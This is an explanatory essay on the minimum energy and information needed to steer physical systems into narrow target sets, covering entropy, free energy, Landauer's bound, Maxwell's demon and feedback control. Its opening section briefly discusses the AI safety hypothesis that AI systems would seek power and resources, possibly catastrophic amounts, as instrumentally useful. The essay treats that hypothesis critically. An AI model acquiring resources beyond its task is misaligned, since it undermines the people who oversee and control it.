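# The thermodynamic and informational costs of steering physical systems toward narrow targets

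## What does steering toward a narrow target mean in physics?

Steering a physical system means acting on it so that it ends up in one of a chosen set of states from varying starting points. A thermostat does this to the air in a room, and a builder does it to a pile of bricks. The chosen states form the target set, and the target is narrower when they make up a smaller share of all the states the system could be in. Under the second law of thermodynamics, if steering lowers the system's entropy, entropy elsewhere must rise by at least as much. Steering also takes information, which must be stored in a physical memory. The question is whether a narrower target must therefore require more energy and information, and if so, how much more.

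Whether greater precision requires more energy matters especially to AI safety researchers, because many of them hold that acquiring resources is useful for almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects and criticises recent versions of this claim. If every extra degree of precision used up energy, physics would seem to support the claim, because a machine with even a modest goal could always achieve it a little more exactly by getting a little more energy. But this wouldn't show how much energy the machine would pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that it is a much stronger claim that machines would seek catastrophic amounts of resources, and that this claim needs its own support. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but doubts that it predicts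 much about an agent whose goals are unknown.

Some writers have also applied thermodynamic terms directly to AI. *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* (2024) compares data centres to power plants and calls the centres' output "cognitive work", meaning directed changes in the world's information that would rarely happen by chance. One commenter found the analogy superficial because physical work obeys laws that let engineers keep accounts of it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm, and a short password can give access to a great deal of optimization. The essay's author replied that information theory supplies the missing laws. It is hard to say who is right without knowing what the bits in the argument measure.

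### Flint's definition

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint defined steering in physical terms in *The ground of optimization* (2020). In Flint's sense, an optimizing system tends to evolve toward a small target set from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way.

The essay's everyday example is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, a power source, materials, a blueprint and a reason to work. The contents of the chamber will evolve toward a state that includes a house, and if someone pulls down a wall overnight, the crew will rebuild it the next day. A billiard table doesn't steer toward a target in this sense, because if someone nudges a moving ball, the balls come to rest somewhere else. Flint counts the crew and the bricks as one system and doesn't require identifying which part does the steering. A tree also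 qualifies, even though no part of it controls the whole.

Flint acknowledges that if the chamber stays sealed for long enough, the power runs out, the house decays, and only a uniform gas remains. To address this, Flint proposes either assuming that power comes in from outside or asking only what the system does up to some fixed time. Either approach is reasonable for defining optimization, but both assume away the question of what optimization costs, which has to be answered with physics.

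### States, entropy and energy

Suppose a box contains four gas molecules and we record only whether each one is in the left or right half. A *microstate* specifies which half every molecule is in, so there are 16 microstates. A *macrostate* is a group of microstates. "Two on each side" includes six of them, and "all four on the left" includes only one. According to *Energy, Entropy, Information, and Intelligence* (2012), a microstate of a real gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule, while pressure, volume and temperature determine the macrostate.

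*Entropy* measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over the microstates. In bits it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the microstates and p is the probability of each. With all 16 microstates equally likely, the entropy of the four molecules is 4 bits. For someone who learns that there are two on each side it falls to log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, and for someone who learns that all four are on the left it falls to zero. Baez (2024) describes entropy as the information we lack about a situation but could in principle learn. Physicists usually multiply by Boltzmann's constant k and write the result in joules per kelvin, in which one bit is a tiny amount, about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴.

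*Thermodynamic Entropy as Information* (2025) tested whether this count of missing bits is the same entropy that chemists measure by heating things. A compression algorithm, applied to simulation data for solids and liquids, found the smallest number of bits that would describe the microstate to a finite precision. After the change of units, that number matched the thermodynamic entropy.

*Temperature* determines how much heat it takes to raise a body's entropy by a given amount. When a small amount of heat dE flows into a body at temperature T, the body's entropy rises by dE/T. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, adding one bit of entropy takes about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. At 600 K, it takes twice as much.

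*Free energy* is the energy that a system can give up as work when its surroundings are at a given temperature. For a system at that temperature, it equals the system's energy minus temperature times entropy. A single molecule confined to the left half of a box at 300 K can push a piston until the molecule is free to move throughout the box. If the piston moves slowly enough, the molecule does 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. Its energy ends up unchanged because it absorbs an equal amount of heat from the surroundings, but its entropy rises by one bit, so its free energy falls by the amount of the work.

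*Relative entropy*, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. A coin that lands heads three times in four is 0.19 bits away from a fair coin, and a coin that always lands heads is 1 bit away. *Mutual information*, I(X;A) = H(X) + H(A) − H(X,A), measures how many bits of information A gives about X. Suppose X is the state of a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and A is a sensor's reading of it. A perfect sensor gives 1 bit, a sensor that is wrong one time in ten gives 0.53 bits, and one that is wrong half the time gives 0 bits.

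### Counting narrowness in bits

A target is n bits narrow if chance alone would hit it one time in 2ⁿ. Having all four molecules on the left is a one-in-16 event, so that target is 4 bits narrow. A one-in-a-million target is about 20 bits narrow, and a one-in-a-trillion target is about 40. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits of independent requirements add. A target that requires all four molecules on the left and ten fair coins landing heads is 4 + 10 = 14 bits narrow.

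Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed this way of counting in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks the possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the actual outcome, and takes the base-two logarithm of that share's reciprocal. The second-best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, or 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) expresses the same count in terms of a default distribution, which describes what would happen if nobody acted. If a process always lands in an n-bit target, the relative entropy between the distribution it produces and the default is at least n bits, and exactly n bits if the process leaves the relative odds inside the target unchanged.

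The measured narrowness of a target depends heavily on the default it is compared with. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and thought that finding the right default was more or less the whole problem. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best of all possible worlds and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both presses take the same effort. A count of narrowness therefore describes an outcome relative to a baseline and does not measure the effort or energy used to reach it.

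### Three different counts of bits

Much of the confusion about the cost of steering comes from mixing up three quantities, all measured in bits: the narrowness of the outcome, the thermodynamic entropy of the matter involved, and how much a controller has to learn about the system's current state.

They can differ enormously for a single object. Baez uses the example of a car's licence plate. With seven characters and 36 choices for each, a particular plate number is about 36 bits narrow if the default is a random string. The plate itself is some 150 grams of aluminium, whose thermodynamic entropy comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits, nearly all of it detail about the atoms that no driver will ever need. And the press that stamps the plate has to learn next to nothing about the blank in front of it, since the die forces the metal into the same shape whatever the atoms are doing. (The press does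 have to hold the number. But that is a fact about which target somebody chose, and it involves no measurement of the metal.)

When water freezes, the entropy of the matter changes hugely while the other two counts stay near zero. According to Baez (2022), in *Information*, liquid water at room temperature has 12.14 bits of entropy per molecule and ice has 7.11. Turning a gram of the liquid into ice therefore removes about 1.7 × 10²³ bits. (The gram of liquid starts with about 4 × 10²³ bits; Baez's printed total is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error.) Water in a running freezer turns to ice by default, so "frozen" is about zero bits narrow against that baseline. The freezer also measures no molecules.

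*Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes preference from physical entropy using the example of a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows how the switch is set. If someone forces it to "saved", one bit of entropy has to go elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. Nobody cares about the photon, so everyone considers the world improved, even though its total physical entropy has not gone down.

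The bit has to go somewhere because the microscopic laws carry different microstates to different microstates. The entropy of a sealed system, described in full detail, therefore stays constant, as Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd note in their 1999 paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. So a sealed system cannot literally funnel many microstates into a few. At Flint's building site, the positions of the bricks converge, but the differences between starting points end up in other variables, mostly the random motion of molecules. This is a good reason to expect steering to use some energy, but it does not settle how much, or whether the energy can be recovered.

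The information a controller needs depends on the actions available to it. Blind control acts without using the system's current state, while feedback control measures the system first and chooses an action based on the result.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the difference with a system that has two equally likely states, 0 and 1. If the target is 0, it is one bit narrow. A controller that can only leave the state alone or flip it must first learn the state, which takes one bit of information. Blind control doesn't help here, because a random bit is still random after a flip. If the controller can instead use an action that sends both states to 0, it doesn't need to learn anything, though the erased bit goes into the surroundings, like the photon from the switch. The same target can therefore require one bit of knowledge or none, depending on the available actions. Each bit the controller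 gathers can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could.

### How small is small?

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin of attraction, but Flint never says how small, and readers of the essay have objected to this.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, devised the bottle cap as a test case for definitions like this one. A cap keeps water in a bottle, a small part of the space the water could occupy, yet nobody wants to call a bottle cap an optimizer. *The ground of optimization* rules it out because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set. But someone had to choose that starting set. If it includes water vapour anywhere in the room, and the cap is replaced with a membrane that lets molecules in but not out, the bottle meets the definition. A passive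 membrane cannot do that to a gas at a uniform temperature. It would be a Maxwell's demon, an imaginary sorter of molecules that seems to violate the second law. The definition's wording does not distinguish this impossible bottle from one that a person could build.

The universe as a whole is a different kind of hard case. It drifts toward maximum entropy, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already at or close to maximum entropy, so the target fills almost the entire basin. Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is an extremely weak one. There is no agreed criterion for settling such cases. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition and leans toward including anything with an attractor, even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

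If all the starting states in the basin are equally likely, a target that takes up half of the basin is one bit narrow, and a target that takes up one part in 2¹⁰⁰ is a hundred bits narrow. Flint's definition sets no threshold for "small", and as the target grows to fill the basin, its narrowness shrinks to zero. Knowing only that something is an optimizing system therefore gives no minimum for the energy or information needed to reach the target. Calculating a minimum requires specifying the target set, the default distribution, the actions available to the system, and its surroundings. The surroundings matter for the gram of ice, for example, because water freezes unaided in a freezer that is already cold, but in a warm kitchen somebody has to run a refrigerator.

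## When does reaching a narrow target use up free energy?

Steering a system into a narrow target requires work only if it raises the system's free energy. When a pond freezes, the water ends up in a far narrower set of states, but nobody has to supply work to make the ice form. Squeezing a gas into half its volume, by contrast, always takes work.

### Many states cannot become one

A particle can be in the left or right half of a box, and an atom beside it can point down or up, so together they have four possible states. Because the laws of motion never merge two states into one, any process only rearranges these four. The table shows a process that swaps the particle's state with the atom's.

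| Particle and atom before | Particle and atom after |
|---|---|
| left, down | left, down |
| right, down | left, up |
| left, up | right, down |
| right, up | right, up |

Suppose the atom is certain to point down at the start, while the particle is equally likely to be on either side. Then the particle always ends up on the left, which is a one-bit target. But the atom now points down or up with equal probability, depending on where the particle started. The bit of uncertainty has moved into the atom, and running the swap backwards would return it to the particle. The atom could take on this uncertainty only because its own direction was certain at the start. If its direction had been random too, the particle would have stayed as random as before.

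Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, describes a molecule trapped by a partition in the left or right half of a cylinder. Turning the cylinder through ninety degrees makes the molecule's horizontal position independent of where it started. In that limited sense the turn resets the molecule, but its height now depends on its starting side.

Real particles have continuously varying positions and momenta, so physicists replace the list of states with a *phase space*, in which each point specifies the position and momentum of every particle. The possible starting states fill a region of this space. As an isolated system evolves, the region can bend and stretch, but its volume stays the same. This is Liouville's theorem, which *Liouville's theorem and the foundation of classical mechanics* (2019) explains as a condition under which states do not lump together.

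*The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem* (Dewar and Maritan, 2011) retells E. T. Jaynes's short argument for the second law, which uses Liouville's theorem. If an isolated system prepared in macrostate A always ends up in macrostate B, every microstate in A must evolve into a microstate in B. By the theorem, these final microstates fill the same volume as A, so B must be at least as large as A. The entropy of a macrostate is k times the logarithm of its volume, so a change that happens every time can't lower the entropy of an isolated system. The reverse change can still happen by chance, with a probability of roughly A's volume divided by B's. The probability that a mole of gas will gather in one half of its container is one in 2 to the power of 6 × 10²³.

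Entropy can rise even though phase-space volume never changes. Norton explains this with a gas escaping into an empty chamber. The region of possible states keeps its volume but stretches into thin tendrils that reach every part of the chamber. Anyone who describes the gas only by its volume and temperature can't follow the tendrils, so they have to count all the states of a gas that fills the chamber.

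### The second law with a heat bath

In practice, the surroundings that take up the entropy are usually something like the air in a room, which is large, close to equilibrium and at a steady temperature T. Physicists call such surroundings a heat bath. A bath in equilibrium already has the most entropy possible for its energy, so it has no room for more in the way that the downward-pointing atom did. To take on more entropy, it has to take on energy, in the form of heat. This is how removing entropy comes to have an energy cost. (Heat is not the only way to remove it. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that a machine can also export entropy by randomizing the arrangement of something in its environment, much as the swap randomized the atom.)

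Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *An improved Landauer Principle with finite-size corrections*, derive the amount of heat in a few lines. Entropy, mutual information and relative entropy use natural logarithms here because the algebra is simpler. Entropy is therefore S = −k Σ p ln p, and one bit equals k ln 2.

At the start, the system and the bath are independent, so their total entropy is the sum of their separate entropies. The process only reshuffles joint states, which leaves the total unchanged. Afterwards, the state of the system usually gives some information about the state of the bath, and the total is then the sum of the separate entropies minus k times the mutual information I. The changes in the separate entropies must therefore satisfy

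ΔS_system + ΔS_bath = k I ≥ 0.

So if the system's entropy falls, the bath's must rise by at least as much. When a bath that starts in equilibrium absorbs heat Q, its entropy rises by at most Q/T. This gives

Q ≥ −T ΔS_system.

The remaining step is conservation of energy. The work W put into the process either raises the system's energy E or leaves as heat, so W = ΔE + Q, and therefore

W ≥ ΔE − T ΔS_system = ΔF,

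where F = E − TS is the system's free energy.

The derivation assumes that nothing outside the system and the bath takes part, that the bath starts in equilibrium and independent of the system, and that their joint evolution never merges states. Reeb and Wolf show that the bound on heat can fail if any of these assumptions is false. For instance, if the bath already holds a perfect copy of the system's state, a process can use the copy to reset the system without releasing heat.

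They also find that the task must release slightly more heat when the bath is small. By their formula, resetting a random bit with a bath that has only 1,024 states releases at least 2.7% more heat than kT ln 2. A large enough bath can make the excess arbitrarily small, and the excess is negligible when the bath is the air in a room.

The total entropy in this derivation never rises. *Entropy production as correlation between system and reservoir* (Esposito, Lindenberg and Van den Broeck, 2009) explains that only the sum of the system's and the bath's separate entropies rises, and that this sum differs from the total because the two become correlated. In the paper's calculations for a single quantum spin, entropy production rose and fell when the bath was small, sometimes returning almost to zero, but rose and stayed up when the bath was large. Correlations with a large bath are spread over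 so many of its parts that they are effectively impossible to retrieve.

### Distance from equilibrium

The quantity F = E − TS has a value for any probability distribution, including distributions that don't last. A system left in contact with a bath settles into its equilibrium distribution π, in which a state i with energy E_i has probability π_i = e^(−E_i/kT)/Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the equilibrium free energy is F_eq = −kT ln Z. For any other distribution p, the definition of relative entropy gives

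kT D(p‖π) = kT Σ p ln p − kT Σ p ln π = −TS + E + kT ln Z,

which rearranges to

F[p] = F_eq + kT D(p‖π).

So a system out of equilibrium has extra free energy in proportion to its distance from equilibrium, and each bit of that distance is worth kT ln 2 of work. Esposito and Van den Broeck (2011), in *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium*, combine this with the second law to get the least work for moving between any two distributions:

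W ≥ F[final] − F[initial].

If the system's energy levels are the same before and after, F_eq cancels, and the minimum work depends only on the change in distance from equilibrium. *Conservation Laws and Work Fluctuation Relations in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2018) derives the same kind of limit for chemical reactions, where the relative entropy is also the maximum work a mixture can yield as it relaxes to equilibrium.

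This inequality is stricter than the textbook version of the second law, which compares only equilibrium states. Resetting a random bit leaves the memory's equilibrium free energy unchanged, so the textbook version would allow the reset without any work, while the version with F[p] requires kT ln 2 of work. *Spontaneous fluctuation-symmetry breaking and the Landauer principle* (2021) argues for keeping the two inequalities distinct for this reason.

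The work required depends on the starting state as much as on the final one. A system that starts far from equilibrium can supply some or all of the work, and the minimum work can even be negative, so that the process could deliver work. *Experimental nonequilibrium memory erasure beyond Landauer's bound* (Ciampini, Wenzl and colleagues, 2021) restates Landauer's principle in terms of relative entropies to include memories that start far from equilibrium.

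Esposito and Van den Broeck describe how to extract all the available work from a system that is out of equilibrium. Their method suddenly changes the energy levels so that the current distribution becomes the equilibrium one, then changes them very slowly to their final values. Running the steps in reverse would prepare the original state with the least possible work. They present this as a proof of principle, because it might require separate control over a huge number of energy levels.

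Now suppose that a system starts in equilibrium and has to end up in a target set that has probability q in equilibrium. The cheapest final distribution keeps the relative odds inside the target and gives everything outside it a probability of zero. Inside the target, each p_i is then π_i/q, so D(p‖π) = ln(1/q), and with the same energy levels before and after, the least work is

W_min = kT ln(1/q).

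Any other distribution inside the target is further from equilibrium and requires more work. If the default distribution is the equilibrium one, a target n bits narrow has q = 2⁻ⁿ, so reaching it takes at least n kT ln 2 of work. At 300 K, a one-in-a-million target takes at least 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and a one-in-a-trillion target takes at least twice that.

In this special case, the target's narrowness sets the minimum work. But many systems don't start in equilibrium, and many targets are narrow only relative to a default other than equilibrium. In general, the minimum work depends on how uncertain the starting state is and on how far the system is from equilibrium at the start and at the end.

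### Gas, ice, a dial and a ball

Suppose a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, starts in equilibrium at 300 K, and the target is to have all of it in the left half of its container. Each molecule is there half the time, so for N molecules q is 2 to the power of −N, and the least work is NkT ln 2. This comes to about 1.7 kilojoules, roughly enough to bring a teaspoon of water from room temperature to the boil. Goshen College's *Free vs isothermal expansion* gives a matching figure for a gas that slowly doubles its volume, which delivers 1.73 million joules per thousand moles. The energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, so a slow compression at constant temperature doesn't change it, and all 1.7 kilojoules pass into the surroundings as heat.

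Freezing a mole of water, about 18 grams, removes nearly four times as much entropy as halving the volume of a mole of gas. The water loses 22.1 joules per kelvin, or 3.8 bits per molecule, while the gas loses one bit per molecule. (Baez's figures for water and ice differ by about 5 bits because that water starts at room temperature.) Yet below 0 °C, freezing takes no work. The figures in the University of Central Florida's *The Second and Third Laws of Thermodynamics* show why. A mole of water releases 6.00 kilojoules of heat as it freezes. At −10 °C, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by 22.8 joules per kelvin, which is 0.7 more than the water loses. Freezing therefore lowers the free energy, and the liquid is the state that is out of equilibrium. At +10 °C, the same heat would add only 21.2 joules per kelvin to the surroundings. Total entropy would then fall by 0.9 joules per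 kelvin, so freezing the water would take at least about 250 joules of work.

The least work needed to reach a narrow target depends on how uncertain the starting state is. Suppose a dial has a million positions, all with the same energy, and the target is position zero. If every position is equally likely, then q is one in a million, and the least work is kT ln 10⁶, or about 20 kT ln 2. But if the operator knows that the dial is at position 417,203, turning it back by 417,203 steps is enough. That turn would take different starting positions to different final positions, so it merges no states and requires no minimum work. Friction will use some energy, but a better bearing and a slower turn can bring this as close to zero as desired. The target is equally narrow in both cases, but a dial in a known position is already about 20 bits from equilibrium, and the turn only moves it to another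 state at the same distance.

The operator can also waste this advantage by using a mechanism that works from any position, first letting the dial drift freely and then pushing it to zero. Bennett analyses a two-position device of this kind. If the dial's position was known, freeing it makes the position random without yielding any work, and pushing the dial to zero then takes the full 20 kT ln 2. If the position was already random, freeing the dial wastes nothing, and a slow enough push transfers the dial's entropy to the bath reversibly.

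Norton rejects the idea that not knowing a system's state adds to its thermodynamic entropy. Norton attributes the minimum heat to the need for a single procedure that works on every starting state and leaves no trace of which one it was. The operator's knowledge of the odds makes no difference. For an evenly random dial, this gives the same minimum heat as the standard formula. For a two-position switch that is on nine times in ten, the standard minimum is 0.33 kT, while Norton's is kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. Norton knows of no procedure that achieves the lower figure. Reeb and Wolf, however, construct processes that come arbitrarily close to the standard minimum on average, given a large enough heat bath. The disagreement doesn't affect the dial in a known position, because the operator can choose a turn for that position alone. How the operator learned the position and what happens to the record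 afterwards is a separate problem, which gives rise to the puzzle about Maxwell's demon.

In the last case, someone releases a 100-gram ball from the rim of a smooth, hemispherical bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres, and it rolls back and forth until it settles at the bottom. This uses up free energy even though nobody pushes the ball, because about 0.1 joules of gravitational energy turns into heat. That is more than 10¹⁹ times kT ln 2, but ending up within a tenth of a millimetre of the bottom is only a 20-bit target if the default is a random spot in the bowl. A circle of that radius takes up a millionth of the bowl's area as seen from above. The heat depends on the height of the rim, and it would be the same if the target were a hundred times smaller.

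Shrinking the target at the bottom of the bowl makes practically no difference to the least work until the target is extremely small. In equilibrium at 300 K, random thermal motion shifts the ball by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres in each horizontal direction, which is less than the width of an atom. For any target much larger than this, q is almost exactly 1, so kT ln(1/q) is practically zero. Below that size, each time the target's radius is halved, the least work rises by about 2 kT ln 2, or one bit for each horizontal direction.

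### Stored work and dissipated work

The work put into a system has two parts. One part raises the system's free energy, and it is possible in principle to get this part back. The rest is dissipation, which is T times the total entropy produced and is lost for good:

W = ΔF + T × (entropy produced).

The second law requires only that the entropy produced is not negative. The minimum dissipation in the examples above is therefore zero, and all of the minimum work is stored.

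The compressed gas stores 1.7 kilojoules of free energy, even though it released that much heat during compression and its internal energy has not changed. If the piston moves back slowly, the gas draws the same amount of heat from the room and returns all the work, just as a single molecule in half a box does. A process can therefore release a lot of heat and still be reversible, with no work dissipated.

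Esposito and Van den Broeck use a gas in half a box to show how the stored work can be lost. Removing the wall that holds the gas in the left half leaves all the molecules there for an instant, with the gas N ln 2 away from its new equilibrium. If the wall goes back immediately and the gas then pushes it slowly across the box, the full NkT ln 2 comes out as work. If the gas spreads through the box first, none of it does. The gas gains the same entropy either way, but the surroundings offset that gain only in the slow expansion, by losing the same amount.

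The same distinction applies to the dial and the ball. Moving a dial from an unknown position to zero stores about 20 kT ln 2 of free energy for as long as the dial stays there, and a suitable device could recover the work by letting the dial slowly become random again. If the dial's position is already known, using the any-position mechanism dissipates that amount instead. The ball dissipates its 0.1 joules as it settles, but only because nothing captures the energy. With a thread over a pulley, the falling ball could have raised another weight.

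If a battery drives the piston, the battery's free energy falls as the gas's rises. In an ideal, infinitely slow compression, the gas gains exactly as much free energy as the battery loses, so reaching the target stores free energy in the gas without using any up. Compressing the gas in a finite time dissipates some extra work, which the battery must also supply and which letting the gas expand again cannot recover.

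## What can information buy, and what does it cost?

One bit of information about a physical system makes it possible to extract at most kT ln 2 of work. Gathering the bit and later clearing it from memory together require at least as much work. Physicists took more than a century to establish this, mostly by arguing about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seemed to extract work without expending any.

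The dial with a million positions raises the same puzzle. An operator who knows the dial's position appears able to return it to zero without doing work. If knowledge had no thermodynamic cost, anyone could use it to break the second law.

### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas at a uniform temperature, divided down the middle by a wall with a small hole. A tiny being watches the molecules and opens or closes the hole. *Information Thermodynamics* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2011) describes how the being lets fast molecules through from right to left and slow ones from left to right. The left side heats up and the right side cools down. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, and the overall effect would be to turn heat from a single body into work, which the second law forbids.

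Maxwell called the creature in his thought experiment a "very observant and neat-fingered being", and William Thomson later named it a demon. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) interprets the experiment as an attempted counterexample to the second law of thermodynamics. On this interpretation, the law is only approximately true, and someone who knew enough about the hidden details of a gas could violate it.

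The demon is a feedback controller because it measures individual molecules and acts on the results. Nobody in the nineteenth century could control molecules this way, so physicists could safely leave the possibility out of thermodynamics. Bennett sets aside questions about the demon's intelligence by replacing the demon with an automatic mechanism that obeys the same laws as the gas. The remaining problem is to find the step at which this mechanism must increase the entropy of its surroundings.

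### Szilard's engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule and one bit. With the demon's memory included, his engine works as follows:

1. A single molecule moves freely in a box at temperature T. The demon's memory is blank.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on one side.
3. The demon measures which side the molecule is on, and the memory records "left" or "right".
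4. The partition now serves as a piston. If the record is "left", the demon lets the molecule push the piston slowly to the right-hand end, and if the record is "right", to the left-hand end.
5. The demon resets the memory to blank.

In step 4, the molecule exerts a pressure of kT/V on the piston, where V is the volume it can move in. Adding up the work as V doubles gives kT ln 2.

After step 4 the box is as it was at the start, and a little heat from the surroundings has turned into work. The only other change is in the memory. The table shows the entropy in bits. The molecule's column counts only the uncertainty about which half of the box it is in, and the last column gives the change in the surroundings' entropy since the start.

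| Stage | Molecule | Memory | Mutual information | Molecule and memory together | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After measuring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After expansion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| After resetting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to 1, so total entropy never falls. The expansion removes one bit of entropy from the surroundings but leaves the memory holding a random bit that is no longer correlated with anything. Resetting the memory returns that entropy to the surroundings and takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which is all the work the engine produced.

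Just after the measurement, the memory matches the molecule's position, so the demon could use that position to clear the memory with no minimum amount of work. But this would only undo the measurement. Once the one-molecule gas has expanded through the box, the molecule's position is no longer correlated with the record, and the demon has to clear the record as it would any random bit.

A demon could put off the reset by using a new memory cell for each cycle, with the blank memory acting as a kind of fuel. With a million blank cells at 300 K, the demon could turn 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat into work before the memory was full.

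### The argument over which step pays

Most readers took Szilard to mean that the measurement must produce entropy. Bennett finds the paper ambiguous because Szilard attributes the entropy increase to the measurement in most of it, but to the reset in the detailed mathematics at the end. Bennett suspects that Szilard cared less about where in the cycle entropy rises than about showing that it must rise.

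In 1951 the physicist Léon Brillouin used a specific model of measurement to argue that measuring takes more than kT ln 2 of work. In his model, a demon needs light to see a molecule, and he attributed the work required to the energy of the photon.

Dennis Gabor also looked to light to explain the energy needed to detect the molecule, and he considered an engine designed to produce much more work per cycle. A light-triggered trap catches the molecule when it wanders into one end of a long cylinder, and the one-molecule gas then expands through the whole length. If the cylinder is X times as long as the trapped region, the expansion yields kT ln X of work, so a long enough cylinder should yield more than any fixed amount of energy needed to trigger the trap.

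Bennett refutes this by adapting Richard Feynman's argument about ratchets, which requires no theory of light. A trap that dissipates energy E when it closes has a probability of e^(−E/kT) of running backwards and releasing the molecule. For a cylinder a thousand times the length of the trapped region, the expansion yields 6.9 kT of work. If the trap dissipates more than this, the engine uses more energy than it produces. If it dissipates less, the engine runs in reverse, compressing the molecule and then letting it escape.

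Brillouin's argument covers only one way of measuring, so it doesn't establish how much entropy every measurement must produce. In 1961, Rolf Landauer found a minimum for resetting memory that holds whatever method is used, by thinking about computers rather than Maxwell's demon. He started with a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 and is then reset to 0. Because the laws of motion never merge two states into one, the difference between the two starting states must survive, either in parts of the computer that don't carry information or in the surroundings.

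Suppose that the cell's two states have the same energy and the same internal entropy. The reset then lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2 and leaves its energy unchanged. Putting this into the inequality Q ≥ −TΔS for a system in contact with a heat bath gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2,

and the work must be at least as large, since the cell keeps none of the energy. This is the Landauer bound.

A one-molecule box can also serve as a memory cell that reaches the bound. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset the cell, someone removes the partition and then slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The push takes kT ln 2 of work. As with freeing the dial, removing the partition wastes nothing if the bit was random.

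Landauer's argument applies to any operation whose input can't be recovered from its result. Bennett showed in 1982 that measurement need not be such an operation. Copying a bit x into a blank cell y means adding x to y, and subtracting x from y undoes this exactly. No states merge, so a slow enough mechanism can copy the bit with as little dissipation as desired. Bennett described a memory that measures Szilard's molecule in this way.

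The irreversible step can be hard to spot. Bennett discusses a demon, proposed by two critics, that runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each routine is reversible on its own and ends by putting the memory into the same standard state, so the demon appears never to erase anything. But both routines then return to the same first instruction, where the demon's state no longer shows which one it just ran. Two histories have merged, and the Landauer bound applies to that merger. Some physicists still attribute the entropy increase to measurement, as in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025).

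### The second law with feedback

Szilard's engine uses one perfect bit. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda extended the accounts to measurements of any quality. If a controller measures a system at temperature T and gains mutual information I, the average work it can extract is limited by

W_extracted ≤ −ΔF + kT I,

where ΔF is the change in the system's free energy. Here I is in natural units, in which one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69. Without the last term, this is the ordinary second law. In Szilard's engine ΔF is zero and I is ln 2, so the limit is kT ln 2, and the engine reaches it.

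Sagawa and Ueda (2013), in *Role of Mutual Information in Entropy Production under Information Exchanges*, derive the extra term by following the entropy of the system, the memory and the heat bath together. The total is the sum of the three separate entropies minus k times the mutual information between system and memory. While the controller acts, the memory keeps its record and its own entropy doesn't change. The mutual information falls from I to whatever remains at the end, I_left. Since the total can't fall,

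ΔS_system + ΔS_bath ≥ −k (I − I_left).

So the system and the bath can together lose only as much entropy as the controller uses up in mutual information. The controller can use at most I, which sets the limit on work. *Entropic balance with feedback control* (2025) explains that the information term appears only because the description leaves out the controller's internal state. *Precision and cost of feedback cooling* (2025) makes a similar point about feedback cooling, where a system can seem to break the second law only while it uses up its correlations with the controller.

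Information can also take the place of work in steering a system. In *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Feedback Control*, Sagawa and Ueda (2011) stress that feedback can raise a system's free energy without direct input of work. Suppose the target is to have Szilard's molecule trapped in the left half of the box. Compressing it there without measuring its position takes kT ln 2 of work. A controller that has inserted the partition and measured the molecule's side can leave the box alone if the molecule is on the left and turn the box around if it is on the right. Neither action requires a minimum amount of work. The controller has used one bit of information to reach a one-bit target, and the molecule's free energy has risen by kT ln 2.

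Now suppose that the measurement is wrong 10% of the time. The mutual information is then

I = ln 2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.368,

or 0.53 bits, so the engine can yield at most 0.368 kT per cycle. An error rate of one in ten costs nearly half the work.

To reach this limit, the demon has to allow for measurement errors. If it expanded the supposedly occupied side to fill the whole box, then one time in ten it would have to compress the molecule to zero volume, which would take unlimited work. Sagawa and Ueda show that the best plan is to stop the piston when the supposedly occupied side has 90% of the volume. When the measurement is right, the demon extracts kT ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588 kT. When it is wrong, the demon has to put in 1.609 kT. The average is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 kT, which equals the limit. A demon that stopped at 99% would average only 0.22 kT, and one that stopped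 at 99.9% would extract almost nothing on average.

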